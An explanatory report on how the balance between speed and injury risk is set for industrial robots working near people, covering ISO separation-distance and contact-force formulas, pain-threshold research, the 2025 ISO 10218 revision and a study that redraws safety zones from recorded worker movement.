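# Who sets the balance between speed and caution in robots that work near people

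## The trade-off and the people who can set it

Many industrial robots now work without a fence, close enough to people to touch them. With these robots, there is usually a trade-off between higher output and a lower risk of injury. Standards committees, robot makers, installers, certifiers, employers, workers, regulators and courts each decide part of that trade-off, at different times and with different things to lose.

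In an example with invented figures, a robot arm picks metal parts from a rack and hands them to a worker at a bench. For each part, the arm travels 3 metres there and back and spends 4 seconds gripping and releasing, so at a speed of *v* metres per second a cycle lasts 4 + 3/*v* seconds. After a stop command, the arm keeps moving at speed *v* for 0.1 seconds and then brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, so its stopping distance is 0.1*v* + *v*²/5 metres.

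| Setting | Speed (m/s) | Cycle time (s) | Parts per hour | Stopping distance (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 16 | 225 | 4 |
| B | 0.5 | 10 | 360 | 10 |
| C | 1.0 | 7 | 514 | 30 |
| D | 1.5 | 6 | 600 | 60 |
| E (4-metre path, with a needless detour) | 0.5 | 12 | 300 | 10 |

Each row is an operating point, the combination of speed and risk at which a robot runs. Setting E is a mistake, because B stops in the same distance and makes 60 more parts an hour. Among the other four, higher output means a longer stopping distance. These four form the Pareto front, the set of operating points from which neither speed nor safety can improve without the other getting worse. *PCHC* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on humanoid robots, gives the general definition. One way of controlling a robot dominates another if it does better on at least one objective and worse on none, and the front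 consists of the ways that no other dominates.

Good engineering gets a robot onto the front, and better brakes can move the whole front outward, but neither determines whether to choose A or D. The trade-off gets worse as speed rises. Going from A to B saves 6 seconds for 6 centimetres, while going from C to D saves 1 second for 30 centimetres. A plant manager with a late order may still value that second differently from a worker with a hand on the bench.

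Stopping distance is only a stand-in for risk, which the European Union's new machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), defines as a combination of the probability and the degree of injury. Cycle time also varies in practice, because many cells slow or stop the robot whenever someone enters a fixed zone. *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes how cycle times grow when people enter and leave often. A fast arm needs a bigger zone (the next section gives the formula), so a worker who leans in all day could make D slower than C.

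### The parties, in the order in which they act

The first people to set the balance are those who write safety standards, and they have never seen the workplace where a given robot will run. ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, comes from a committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Its latest revision took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). Roberta Nelson Shea, who convenes the working group, is also global technical compliance officer at Universal Robots, which makes collaborative arms. People from industry also lead the subcommittee that drafts the American version. Rocking Robots' *ANSI and A3 publish revised R15.06 industrial robot safety standard* names a Honda safety consultant as its chair and a manager at the robot maker Yaskawa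 Motoman as its vice chair. This overlap is hard to avoid, because some of the people who know most about robot hazards work for companies that sell or use robots. ISO (2025) lists employers and trade unions among the groups that had the chance to take part in drafting.

A standards committee cannot know the details of each job. ISO points out that similar applications carry different risks, and contrasts a small hot metal bolt with a large box of paper tissues. A committee also cannot force anyone to follow its standard. BSI's *BS EN ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025), the British text of the European edition, describes the standard as one voluntary means of meeting the older machinery directive. Firms that follow it gain a legal advantage once the EU cites it in the Official Journal, because they are then presumed to meet the requirements it covers. In the United States, a contract can also give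 firms a reason to comply. OSHA, the federal workplace-safety agency, describes employers writing compliance with the robot standard into the integrator's statement of work.

The manufacturer knows the arm's moving mass, brakes and top speed, but has to guess at the gripper, the part it will hold and the person who will work near it. A faster arm is easier to sell, but an injury can bring claims and recalls, even though the manufacturer's own staff aren't the ones working within the arm's reach. EU law requires the manufacturer to remove hazards by design or minimise the risks first, then add protective measures against the risks that remain, and only then warn people about the rest.

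The integrator is next. This firm builds the robot into a working installation, assesses its risks, and is the first party to see the bench. OSHA expects it to analyse the hazards of each application, ideally together with the employer and the workers. Where the design allows contact, the integrator is also expected to work out the highest tolerable speed from the mass of the arm, the tool and the workpiece. But it has also promised a cycle time, and a cell that misses it may fail acceptance. *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration* notes that firms typically carry out risk assessment and control development separately and at different times. A programmer who wants to cut half a second from the cycle may therefore never have met the person who set the speed limit.

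A certifier (in EU law, a notified body), where one takes part, checks the machine or its safety functions before work starts. It sees designs, test reports and perhaps a demonstration, but knows little about how the machine is used on an ordinary night shift. It earns nothing extra if the customer's line runs faster, but it depends on fees from the firms whose machines it checks. If it passes a dangerous machine, it could damage its reputation and possibly lose its official status.

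The employer then takes over the cell and has a production target to meet. It knows the order book, the shift pattern and any near misses that people report, and it gains money from each second cut from the cycle. It also pays for injuries, through compensation and lost working days. But managers are under pressure to meet the target every hour, while they may deal with a serious injury perhaps once in a career.

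*Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, from Germany's statutory accident insurers (DGUV), reports a survey of 839 people, most of them safety professionals, conducted between 2020 and 2022. On average, respondents estimated that people had bypassed safeguards, temporarily or permanently, on 27.2% of machines, and 50.7% knew of a case in which a superior was aware of it. The estimate was 33% of machines where superiors tolerated the practice and 22.9% where they did not. These are impressions from people who chose to answer, and they cover machines of every kind, so they don't give a rate for robots. The gap between tolerant and strict firms is more informative, although both estimates come from the same respondents.

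Speed can also hurt people whom no robot touches. Brad Greenwood, Gordon Burtch and Kiron Ravindran compared warehouses with and without robots. The robotic warehouses had 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more non-severe ones, such as sprains and repetitive strain, according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025). In online posts, Amazon workers at robotic sites described targets that were in some cases two to three times higher than at traditional ones. Stopping distances do not measure this harm, but the European Union addresses it in a list of ergonomic principles that includes avoiding a work rate set by the machine.

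In ordinary speech the operator is the person at the controls, but EU law uses the word for anyone who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the machine, including the integrator's fitter as well as the worker at the bench. Operators know things that no risk assessment records, such as which part snags and when the arm gets in the way. They gain from speed when they have a quota to meet or are tired of waiting for a slow arm, but they also risk injuring their hands. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 reported accidents in Korea between 2009 and 2019 in which robot-related tasks injured operators, 355 of them in manufacturing. This count shows that the danger is real, but it shows little about the size of the danger without the number of hours worked near robots.

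The danger is also concentrated in particular tasks. OSHA cites Swedish and Japanese studies in which many robot accidents happened during installation, testing, programming and maintenance rather than normal operation. In the German survey, 63.3% of respondents listed troubleshooting and fault clearance among the tasks for which people most often defeat safeguards. Operators therefore often have the strongest reason to defeat a safeguard while doing the kind of work in which robots injure people.

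The last group is exposed persons, whom the European Union defines as anyone wholly or partly in a danger zone. The worker reaching for a part is both an operator and an exposed person, while a colleague taking a short cut past the rack is only an exposed person. OSHA tells inspectors to check that housekeeping and warehouse staff who may pass the perimeter have had awareness training. People who only pass by typically have no access to the settings, earn no bonus that depends on them and don't know which row of the table is in force. The German respondents estimated that safeguards are permanently defeated on 10% of machines, which DGUV considers particularly dangerous because it threatens people who do not know about the change.

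### Who the "user" is

In robotics standards the user is normally the employer. OSHA writes "User, i.e. employer", and ISO describes users as the entity responsible for using robot applications, though its list of interested groups also contains "users/employees". When the trade association A3 (2026) announced that ISO standards "do not address user requirements", it meant the duties of companies that run robots, and the United States has now written a third part of its own standard to cover them. In *RIA TR R15.706-2019* (2019), the Robotic Industries Association had already noted this gap in the previous American standard, which covered the whole supply chain and gave no requirements to the user, the party "responsible for the safety of the robot system in use".

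EU law, by contrast, defines a "professional user" as a natural person who uses or operates a machine at work. Machine-learning papers use the word "user" even more loosely. Li and colleagues use "user-specified trade-off" to mean the weights that somebody enters into a preference-conditioned policy, a learned controller that takes the relative importance of its goals as an input. In *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a review of robots that keep learning after delivery, the user is the person the humanoid serves, whose preference can affect how much force the robot applies.

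In "the user sets the balance", "user" might mean a company, a technician, or the person the robot could hit. The terms "employer", "operator" and "exposed person" distinguish them.

### Limit, default and preference

Suppose the risk assessment for the bench covers speeds up to 1.0 metre per second. That speed is a limit, so setting D is not allowed, and a protective stop halts the arm if it goes faster than C. The speeds the assessment covers are the permitted range. The integrator delivers the cell set to B, 0.5 metres per second, which is a default, a starting value that someone with the right access may change. If the employer lets each operator choose any speed up to C, that choice is a preference.

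All three may appear as numbers on the same screen, so people confuse them. A cautious buyer who mistakes the default for a limit runs at 0.5 for years and loses 154 parts an hour, though the risk assessment doesn't require such a low speed. The opposite mistake is worse. If someone mistakes the limit for a default and raises it to 1.5 on a busy day, the arm needs 60 centimetres to stop in a layout that allows for 30. The European Union's rule addresses this second mistake. Under it, the manufacturer establishes the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment, and neither operators nor the machine itself may change settings where the change could create a hazardous situation.

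Some limits apply only in certain modes. OSHA gives a ceiling of 250 millimetres per second while a technician teaches a robot its movements by hand, often from inside the space the robot can reach. During teaching, setting A applies even if someone would prefer C.

Even within the limit, choosing one option over another affects the risk to people nearby. C needs three times the stopping distance of B, and the person at the bench is exposed to that difference whether or not they chose it. Somebody also chose the limit, deciding that 30 centimetres was acceptable and 60 was not.

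### Why the safety function stands apart from the task program

The arm follows a task program, a list of positions, speeds and gripper commands. The arm's limit is part of a safety function, which the European Union defines as a function that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase the risk. Examples include monitoring a speed limit and capping contact force.

Employers frequently edit task programs to handle a new part or shorten a path, and a technician might enter 5 instead of 0.5. If the speed limit were a line in the same program, a single bad edit could remove it. Engineers therefore enforce the limit in a separate part of the control system, which measures the arm's actual speed and triggers a protective stop if the arm exceeds the limit, regardless of what the task program requested. OSHA's glossary makes the same distinction between the application program,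 which the employer may write and modify, and a limiting device, which restricts the space a robot can reach and works independently of that program. OSHA also describes a less obvious hazard, in which one program calls another with a different speed and surprises people working nearby. An independent limit caps the robot's speed even if nobody foresaw the change.

Separation also keeps the work of proving safety manageable. Safety-related parts of a control system must meet stricter design and testing requirements. A manufacturer can realistically meet these for a small function that rarely changes, but not for a program that a technician rewrites every week.

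It also makes tampering easier to spot. OSHA recommends checking the checksum of the safety settings, a short number computed from the stored values, which normally changes if any of them does. An inspector can compare it with the figure from the last visit without opening the task program, but a match doesn't show that the limit still suits the job. If the employer replaces a smooth plastic part with a sharp steel bracket, the checksum stays the same, but a blow at 1.0 metre per second does more damage. OSHA therefore also wants employers to check periodically that the settings still fit the workpiece.

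## How the ISO robot standards fix the permitted speed

The stopping distances in the bench example include only the arm's own travel. In a real cell, a person may be walking towards the arm while it brakes, and the sensor may detect them late. ISO's rules for robots without fences deal with this in two ways. Under speed and separation monitoring (SSM), the robot slows down or stops early enough to be at rest before anyone can reach it. Under power and force limiting (PFL), a moving robot may touch someone, as long as the force and pressure stay below the limits for the part of the body it hits.

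ISO first published detailed rules for both methods in 2016, in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066, and moved most of them into ISO 10218 in 2025. Neither method gives one safe speed for all robots. The committee wrote formulas and a few fixed numbers. Manufacturers, sensor makers and integrators supply the remaining values, so each of them partly controls the permitted speed.

### Adding up the separation distance

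Pupa, Arrfou and colleagues (2021), in *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration*, set out the specification's six terms for the protective separation distance, the smallest distance at which the robot can still stop before a person reaches it. Three are the distance the arm travels at its old speed before the control system reacts, the distance it travels while braking, and the distance the person walks during that time. The fourth, the intrusion distance, is how far a hand or foot can get into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. The last two allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

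If the arm brakes at a constant rate, the sum is short enough to work out by hand. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) gives it in this form:

*R* = *vt* + *h*(*t* + *v*/*a*) + *v*²/2*a* + *C*

*R* is the required distance, *v* the robot's speed towards the person, *t* the reaction time, *h* the person's speed towards the robot and *a* the braking rate. Braking from speed *v* takes *v*/*a* seconds, so the person walks for *t* + *v*/*a* seconds before the robot stops. *C* covers the intrusion distance and both position errors.

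Suppose the person walks at 1.6 metres per second, the system reacts in 0.1 seconds, the arm brakes at 5 metres per second squared, and *C* is 0.2 metres.

| Term | At 1 m/s | At 2 m/s | Who mainly fixes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's travel before it reacts, *vt* | 0.10 m | 0.20 m | Integrator (speed); makers of the sensor and controller (time) |
| Person's travel, *h*(*t* + *v*/*a*) | 0.48 m | 0.80 m | Committee (walking speed) |
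| Robot's travel while braking, *v*²/2*a* | 0.10 m | 0.40 m | Manufacturer |
| Intrusion and position errors, *C* | 0.20 m | 0.20 m | Sensor maker |
| Required distance, *R* | 0.88 m | 1.60 m | |

Doubling the speed adds 72 centimetres to the required separation. The braking distance quadruples, but the largest increase, 32 centimetres, comes from the person walking further because the faster arm takes longer to stop. The arm at the bench brakes half as hard, at 2.5 metres per second squared. At 1 metre per second it stops in 30 centimetres, but SSM would require 1.30 metres of separation.

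In *Safe physical HRI*, Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019) calculated a separation distance of 1.17 metres for a KUKA arm moving at 1 metre per second, including 0.85 metres to allow for the person walking. For the braking phase they used the arm's average speed, half its top speed, which they describe as a slight departure from the specification's very conservative demands. Using the top speed would have given 1.38 metres. The average is more accurate if the arm brakes steadily, but two competent engineers could apply the same specification to the same arm and get distances 21 centimetres apart.

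### From distance back to speed

A cell with a sensor that measures distance can use the formula in reverse. Solving it for *v* gives the highest speed the robot may have towards a person who is *S* metres away:

*v* = √(*h*² + (*at*)² + 2*a*(*S* − *C*)) − *at* − *h*

With the figures in the table, the arm must stand still when the person is 36 centimetres away. The permitted speed rises to about 0.5 metres per second at 60 centimetres, 1.2 metres per second at 1 metre, and 2 metres per second at 1.6 metres. Pupa and colleagues point out that the limit applies only to movement towards the person. An arm moving away or sideways may go faster, so an integrator can gain speed by turning the path away from where people stand.

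Many cells use a simpler rule than the formula. Engineers divide the floor into a green area where the robot runs at full speed, a yellow one where it slows down and a red one where it stops. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells where a laser scanner watches an inner and an outer field, and the robot's speed rises in a straight line from zero at the edge of the inner field to its normal value at the edge of the outer one. The size of those fields can also depend on how people move, which the next section covers. In the example, the simpler rule is safe but keeps the robot slower than the formula would. A straight line from 0.36 to 1.60 metres would allow 1.0 metre per second at the midpoint, where the formula allows about 1.16.

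A coarse sensor increases the stopping distance even more. If the system tracks only how far a person is from the robot's base, the engineer has to assume that the arm could be fully extended towards that person. For Svarny and colleagues' KUKA arm, this assumption added 0.8 metres of reach, which increased the stopping distance from 1.17 to 1.97 metres.

### Who chose each term

The committee sets the walking speed. Escaida Navarro, Mühlbacher-Karrer and colleagues (2021), in *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics*, give 1.6 metres per second as the value to use when nobody measures the person's speed. Under ISO 13855, a related standard on where to mount safety sensors, engineers use 1.6 metres per second for a walking body and 2.0 for a reaching hand or arm, according to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026). At the higher speed, the robot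 arm in the table would need a separation of 1.00 metre instead of 0.88.

A speed of 1.6 metres per second is a brisk walk, and people in factories sometimes run. Someone jogging at 3 metres per second would cover 90 centimetres while the arm in the example reacted and stopped, and the arm would travel another 20, so a separation of 88 centimetres would not prevent contact. The committee has therefore accepted some risk, and an integrator who follows the formula accepts it too, perhaps without noticing.

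The manufacturer largely determines the braking rate, although a heavy gripper or workpiece makes the arm harder to stop. The sensor maker controls much of the reaction time and most of *C*, the intrusion distance. For light curtains (rows of light beams that trigger a stop when interrupted), ISO 13855 sets *C* at 8(*d* − 14) millimetres, where *d* is the width in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. A curtain that detects a 30-millimetre object needs an extra 128 millimetres, and one that detects a 20-millimetre object needs 48. A firm that buys the finer curtain can therefore place it 8 centimetres closer to the robot.

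These numbers can change after the cell goes into service. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives an illustrative example of a robot that needs 1.90 metres of separation at 1 metre per second. Its braking then weakens from 2.0 to 1.2 metres per second squared, its reaction time grows by 60 milliseconds, and the allowance for sensor error rises by 10 centimetres. The required separation becomes 2.86 metres. Weaker braking accounts for 70 of the extra 96 centimetres, slower reaction for about 16, and sensor error for the other 10. If the robot still keeps a distance of 2 metres, it is 86 centimetres too close. In a real cell, the employer maintains the brakes and decides what the robot carries, and so has a good deal of control over whether the original calculation still holds.

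The integrator chooses the layout and the normal speed, and so has the most direct control over the operating point, but the committee has in effect fixed how much floor space each speed requires. In the example, going from 1.0 to 1.1 metres per second takes about 6 more centimetres, and from 2.0 to 2.1 about 8. Under SSM, a fast robot therefore needs plenty of floor space, and an employer with a cramped workshop has to accept a slow robot or one that keeps stopping.

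The standard formula can slow a robot's work severely. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) simulated a pick-and-place job for 15,000 seconds, just over four hours, using recorded movements of a person. Under the standard formula, the arm ran on average at 15% of its planned speed and finished 41 laps. With a controller that used the person's measured acceleration to predict the smallest gap between person and robot, it finished 994 laps.

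That comparison favors the new method because the faster arm was also free to leave its path, and it strayed far from it. In a real cell, it might hit a fixture or confuse the person next to it. A second version kept the arm close to its path and cut the average path error by 63%. The test also used a recording of a person, who couldn't react to the robot as a real person would. Still, the gap is large, and much of it comes from the committee's assumption that the person keeps walking straight at the robot at a constant speed until the robot has stopped.

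In Parma and colleagues' method, one parameter determines how closely the robot may approach the minimum distance before it brakes. The team chose its value with an automatic search that favoured speed along the path and penalised tracking errors and safety violations. Whoever decides how much a violation counts against speed in such a search also helps set the balance between speed and caution, though that person may think of the job as tuning software.

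### Contact below the pain limit

Speed and separation monitoring (SSM) suits areas where people come and go, but a worker at a bench who reaches for a part every few seconds would keep the arm stopped for much of the shift. For that kind of work, integrators use power and force limiting (PFL), which allows contact but limits how hard the robot can hit someone.

ISO/TS 15066 gives force and pressure limits for different parts of the body, along with a simple model of each part as a mass and a spring. When the arm hits someone, the energy of their motion relative to each other goes into compressing the spring. Setting that energy, ½*μv*², equal to the energy stored in the spring at the maximum force, *F*²/2*k*, gives the highest permitted contact speed:

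*v* = *F*/√(*μk*)

Here *F* is the force limit, *k* is the stiffness of the body part, and *μ* combines the mass of the body part, *m*ₕ, with the mass of the robot, *m*ᵣ: 1/*μ* = 1/*m*ₕ + 1/*m*ᵣ. The specification sets *m*ᵣ to half the mass of the robot's moving parts plus the full mass of its load.

Svarny and colleagues' KUKA arm has 23.9 kilograms of moving parts and carried no load, so *m*ᵣ is 11.95 kilograms. For the chest, *m*ₕ is 40 kilograms and *k* is 25 newtons per millimetre, so *μ* is about 9.2 kilograms and √(*μk*) is about 480 newtons per metre per second. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists a chest limit of 140 newtons for when the robot traps a person against something. For a brief blow, engineers typically allow twice as much, 280 newtons, which gives a permitted speed of 0.58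 metres per second.

Svarny and colleagues got a lower figure because they also checked the pressure. They assumed that the arm might touch the chest with only 1 square centimetre of its surface. For that area, the pressure limit for a brief blow allows 240 newtons, which corresponds to a speed of 0.50 metres per second. They ran the arm at 0.42. If a rounder edge on the tool spread the blow over 2 square centimetres, the force limit would be the stricter one and the permitted speed would rise to 0.58. If the arm carried a 5-kilogram part with the original contact area, the permitted speed would fall to 0.44. The committee set the force and pressure limits, but the gripper's designer can also change the permitted speed by rounding an edge.

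The permitted speed for the same arm varies considerably with the part of the body it might hit. The table uses Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi's values, doubles the force limit for a brief impact, and does not account for pressure.

| Part of the body | Clamping limit (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Mass (kg) | Speed for a brief blow (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 75 | 0.6 | 1.35 |
| Lower arms and wrists | 160 | 40 | 2 | 1.22 |
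| Back and shoulders | 210 | 35 | 40 | 0.74 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 10 | 40 | 0.73 |
| Chest | 140 | 25 | 40 | 0.58 |

The hand and the chest have the same force limit, but a robot arm may hit a free hand more than twice as fast, because the hand weighs little and gets knocked out of the way. An integrator doing the risk assessment therefore has to decide which parts of the body the robot could plausibly hit. A worker who bends down to pick up a dropped screw may put their head where the integrator expected a hand. Firms usually set one constant speed for the worst collision possible at the workplace, according to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*. The arm then moves at that speed even when nobody is near it.

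A cell can also combine the two methods. Svarny and colleagues ran their robot at full speed until a tracked part of the body came within about 1.3 metres, then slowed it to its PFL speed, and stopped it only when the person's head came within 0.6 metres. This arrangement finished the task faster than the others they tested with a person entering the workspace. But their camera and tracking software had no safety rating, so a factory could not have relied on them to protect people.

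Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose another way to raise the permitted speed. Their controller makes the arm behave as if it were lighter when something pushes against it, which reduces *m*ᵣ without changing the force limits. In simulations of two robots, they report higher speeds than with conventional controllers. However, protection would then depend on the controller, which would need the same separation from the task program as a speed limit.

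### Why the limit is pain

The force limits in ISO/TS 15066 come from studies of when contact starts to hurt. Han, Park and colleagues (2022) describe a test of this kind in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*. They fixed one part of a volunteer's body against a support and turned a wheel to push a probe slowly into that part. The volunteer pressed a button when the pressure became painful, and the experimenter continued until the pain was the most the volunteer could bear. The team repeated this at 29 points on the body, photographed the skin at least a day later, and asked whether anything still hurt.

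Pain onset is practical to measure. Researchers can't ethically injure volunteers to find out how much force it takes, and Han and colleagues note that injury experiments have used pig tissue instead, which can't show how a conscious person reacts. They also describe pain onset as a level of pain after which a person would carry on using the robot as it is, whereas someone who had felt the maximum bearable pain would try to avoid it.

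A limit at pain onset should normally leave some margin before injury, but it also reduces output. In the formula, permitted speed is proportional to the force limit, so a limit 50% higher would allow contact 50% faster. Han and colleagues called the existing limits extremely restrictive in terms of efficiency and hoped their measurements would lead to better ones. If a committee set the limit at maximum bearable pain instead, employers would get faster robots that hit the people beside them harder. Doctors and engineers can measure each threshold, but how much pain a worker should put up with for a shorter cycle time isn't a medical or engineering question.

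In *ISO/TS 15066*, a paper named after the specification, Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) object to pain limits for another reason. A risk assessment is supposed to consider how severe an injury could be, which pain thresholds don't show. They would prefer limits based on the robot's properties, such as its mass and speed, and on data about actual injuries. One of the team, Sami Haddadin, discloses that he owns shares in Franka Emika, which makes one of the four arms they tested. His shareholding is no reason to dismiss the argument, but manufacturers have a stake in which limit a committee picks.

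The people in these studies may also differ from those who work near the robots. Han and colleagues tested 40 healthy men in their twenties, all rested and fed, and excluded anyone with diabetes, heart disease or metal implants. Even within that group, pain thresholds varied considerably. A worker of 60 with arthritis might well feel pain sooner. Most studies have tested only clamping. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, a trial of sudden impacts, covered only two places on the body and puts the threshold for impact at about twice that for clamping. The doubling in the table is therefore a reasonable rule of thumb, but researchers have tested it much less than the clamping limits.

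### Two readings of a trapped hand

ISO/TS 15066 sorts contacts between robots and people into transient and quasi-static. Kirschner and colleagues show that its definitions contradict each other when a robot arm presses a worker's hand against the bench, detects the contact and pulls back within a fraction of a second. On one page, a contact counts as quasi-static if the body part can't move away, which would include the trapped hand, but another page also requires the contact to last for an extended time, which would exclude it. A guide from the inspection company TÜV Austria treats contacts of up to half a second as transient if the person can withdraw afterwards.

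How the engineer reads the definition makes a big difference to the permitted speed. If the engineer treats the hand as free, the formula uses the hand's mass of 0.6 kilograms, and Kirschner and colleagues calculate that a UR10e, a mid-sized arm from Universal Robots, may hit it at up to 1.25 metres per second. If the engineer accepts that the bench holds the hand in place, the formula uses an infinite mass, and the limit drops to 0.28 metres per second. (With their stated force limit of 280 newtons, the formula gives 1.36 and 0.31, but the ratio is over four to one either way.)

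Kirschner and colleagues then checked the calculation with a force-measuring device. They didn't try the higher speeds on the hand, because they expected forces above 500 newtons, the most the device could take. At the lower speeds, the four arms produced between 228 and 427 newtons, depending on the arm and the point of contact. The worst result exceeded the limit by 147 newtons at a speed that was supposed to be safe.

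A more accurate estimate of the robot's mass didn't help. For the Franka arm, the team used a full model of how the mass felt at the point of contact changes with the arm's posture. This lowered the estimate from 5.54 to 2.9 kilograms and raised the permitted speed from 0.40 to 0.55 metres per second, but the measured force rose to as much as 413 newtons. The specification's cruder, higher estimate had been offsetting some of the error in the rest of the formula.

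Measuring every contact avoids the faulty formula but takes time. Kirschner and colleagues needed about 52 minutes to find an acceptable speed for one contact point and one body part. Three contact points and two body parts would take more than five hours, and the integrator would have to repeat the work after each change to the cell. An employer who changes products every week has a strong reason either to accept a very low speed or to skip the measurements.

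### What changed in 2025

The group that revised ISO 10218 has 160 members, most of them from industry, according to Nelson Shea (2025) in *Warning! Explicit Content*. Nelson Shea also lists testing laboratories and academics, but nobody who represents the workers next to the machines.

*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the new edition with the 2011 edition. The formulas for the separation distance are now in a normative annex, which a firm must follow if it claims to meet the standard. The pain limits are in an informative annex, which formally only offers guidance, and the committee kept their values unchanged. An integrator could in principle defend a different force limit, but the main text refers to the annex, and few firms will want to justify a higher limit to an inspector or a court.

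The new edition also requires integrators to measure forces and pressures when contact is possible. This should catch errors like those Kirschner and colleagues found, although Hartmann and colleagues expect it to raise engineering costs even for simple jobs. They also say that the definitions now depend on whether the body part can recoil. On that reading, the briefly trapped hand would be a quasi-static contact, and the integrator would have to use the stricter limit.

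The committee dropped the term "collaborative robot" because even an arm that moves cautiously is unsafe to work beside if its gripper holds a knife. The standard now refers only to collaborative applications, which include the tool, the workpiece and the task program. This places more of the responsibility on whoever assembles the robot cell. Nelson Shea adds that employers often buy the equipment and assemble it themselves without realising that Part 2, which covers integration, also applies to them.

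Robots now fall into two classes. Class I is for arms with no more than 10 kilograms of moving mass, a maximum force of 50 newtons and a top speed of 250 millimetres per second. Class II is for all other robots, including nearly all industrial ones. A Class I arm can't reach even the lowest force limit that Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi list, 65 newtons for the face, though a sharp tool could still do harm. The class affects how reliable the safety functions have to be. Standards grade this reliability from PL a, the lowest, to PL e. The usual requirement is PL b for Class I and PL d for Class II, so a manufacturer can save money on the control system by building a weak, slow arm.

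The new edition requires more than 20 safety functions, up from only a few in the 2011 edition, Nelson Shea says. Two functions added in Part 1 limit the robot's stopping time and stopping distance, which directly affect the separation formula. If a robot has these functions, the integrator can use the limits the robot enforces. If it doesn't, the manufacturer has to measure its stopping performance at 33%, 66% and 100% of speed, load and reach.

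Part 2 lists safety functions with a default level of reliability for each. In IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, committee member Matthias Umbreit explains that a designer may use the default or depart from it after a more thorough risk assessment and more paperwork. Umbreit describes the list as informative, while Hartmann and colleagues describe it as normative. The committee has in effect chosen a starting value and made it more work to choose another.

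On 7 September 2026, the European Union cited both parts in its Official Journal under the older machinery directive, so firms that follow them now have the legal advantage described in the previous section. ISO (2016) still lists the 2016 specification as current and due for revision, so for now the same pain limits appear in two valid documents. Nelson Shea expects the specification to become a separate standard.

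Part 2 applies only to workplaces. It excludes hazards from access by the public or "non-working adults", as well as service robots, household products and the movement of robots mounted on mobile platforms. The separation formula and the pain limits therefore apply to an arm that hands parts to a trained worker in a factory, but not to the same arm when a shop owner uses it to hand coffee to customers. The owner has to look for another standard or decide how fast is safe without one. Humanoids raise a further problem because their stopping time depends on their balance and where they are in their stride.

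## Two factory cells with safety zones redrawn from observed movement

The separation formula gives the space each speed needs, but the integrator still has to choose a speed and the space to go with it. At commissioning, nobody knows how many people will walk past the cell on an ordinary day. Five engineers at Fraunhofer IPA, a German research institute for manufacturing, measured that traffic at two working factory cells and used the measurements to propose new zones. They published the results in 2026 in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*.

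In both cells, a laser scanner already monitored a protective field, the area where a person's presence stops the robot. The engineers added a depth camera and left it running for several shifts. Software located up to 18 points on each person's body, calculated the person's position on the floor, and classified them as working at the cell or just passing. Fraunhofer IPA had been developing the device for some years. Its *Robotersicherheit und -vermessung* (2023) describes it as a "Robo-Dashcam" that records how people interact with a robot and then suggests changes to the safety concept.

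### Choosing the zone that loses the least time

The engineers list the protective fields that would fit the cell's layout. For each one, they use the separation formula to find the highest speed it allows. They then replay the recorded movements against every field and count the stops it would have caused. Because each field faces the same recorded traffic, an unusually busy shift can't favour one over another. The method recommends the field with the lowest cost:

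cost = *c*ₛ*λ* + *c*ₚ(1 − *v*/*v*ₙ)

Here *λ* is the number of stops in a given period and *c*ₛ is the time lost to each one, including the restart and the return to full speed. In the second term, *v* is the highest speed the field allows and *v*ₙ is the robot's normal speed, so the bracket is the share of speed lost, which *c*ₚ converts into lost time.

An example with invented stop counts shows how the two terms work against each other. It uses the arm from the previous section's separation table, with a normal speed of 2 metres per second. If the arm moves all the time, an hour at half speed loses 1,800 seconds of work, so *c*ₚ is 3,600 seconds per hour. Each stop loses 15 seconds.

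| Field radius (m) | Highest speed (m/s) | Stops per hour | Lost to stops (s/h) | Lost to low speed (s/h) | Total lost (s/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.5 | 5 | 75 | 2,700 | 2,775 |
| 0.88 | 1.0 | 15 | 225 | 1,800 | 2,025 |
| 1.22 | 1.5 | 40 | 600 | 900 | 1,500 |
| 1.60 | 2.0 | 120 | 1,800 | 0 | 1,800 |

The smallest field is the worst choice here because the arm has to move very slowly, even though hardly anyone sets the field off. The arm could keep its speed in a small field only by braking harder, which the drive train, fixture or workpiece may not withstand when the load is heavy. The largest field lets the arm run at full speed but reaches into the aisle, where passers-by keep stopping it. If half as many people walked past, the largest field would become the best, losing 900 seconds an hour compared with 1,200 for the 1.22-metre field.

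The replay assumes that people would have moved the same way whichever field was in force. Workers who know where the scanner stops the robot may walk around that spot, and if the field shrinks they may start standing closer. The new field would then cause more stops than the replay predicts.

### Injury as a limit with no price

Both terms of the cost function measure lost time, and neither includes injury. The method accounts for safety only earlier, in the separation formula that limits the speed for each field. It assigns each field the highest speed the formula allows, so every candidate is exactly at the safety limit. The optimiser then searches these candidates for higher output, with no reward for a larger safety margin.

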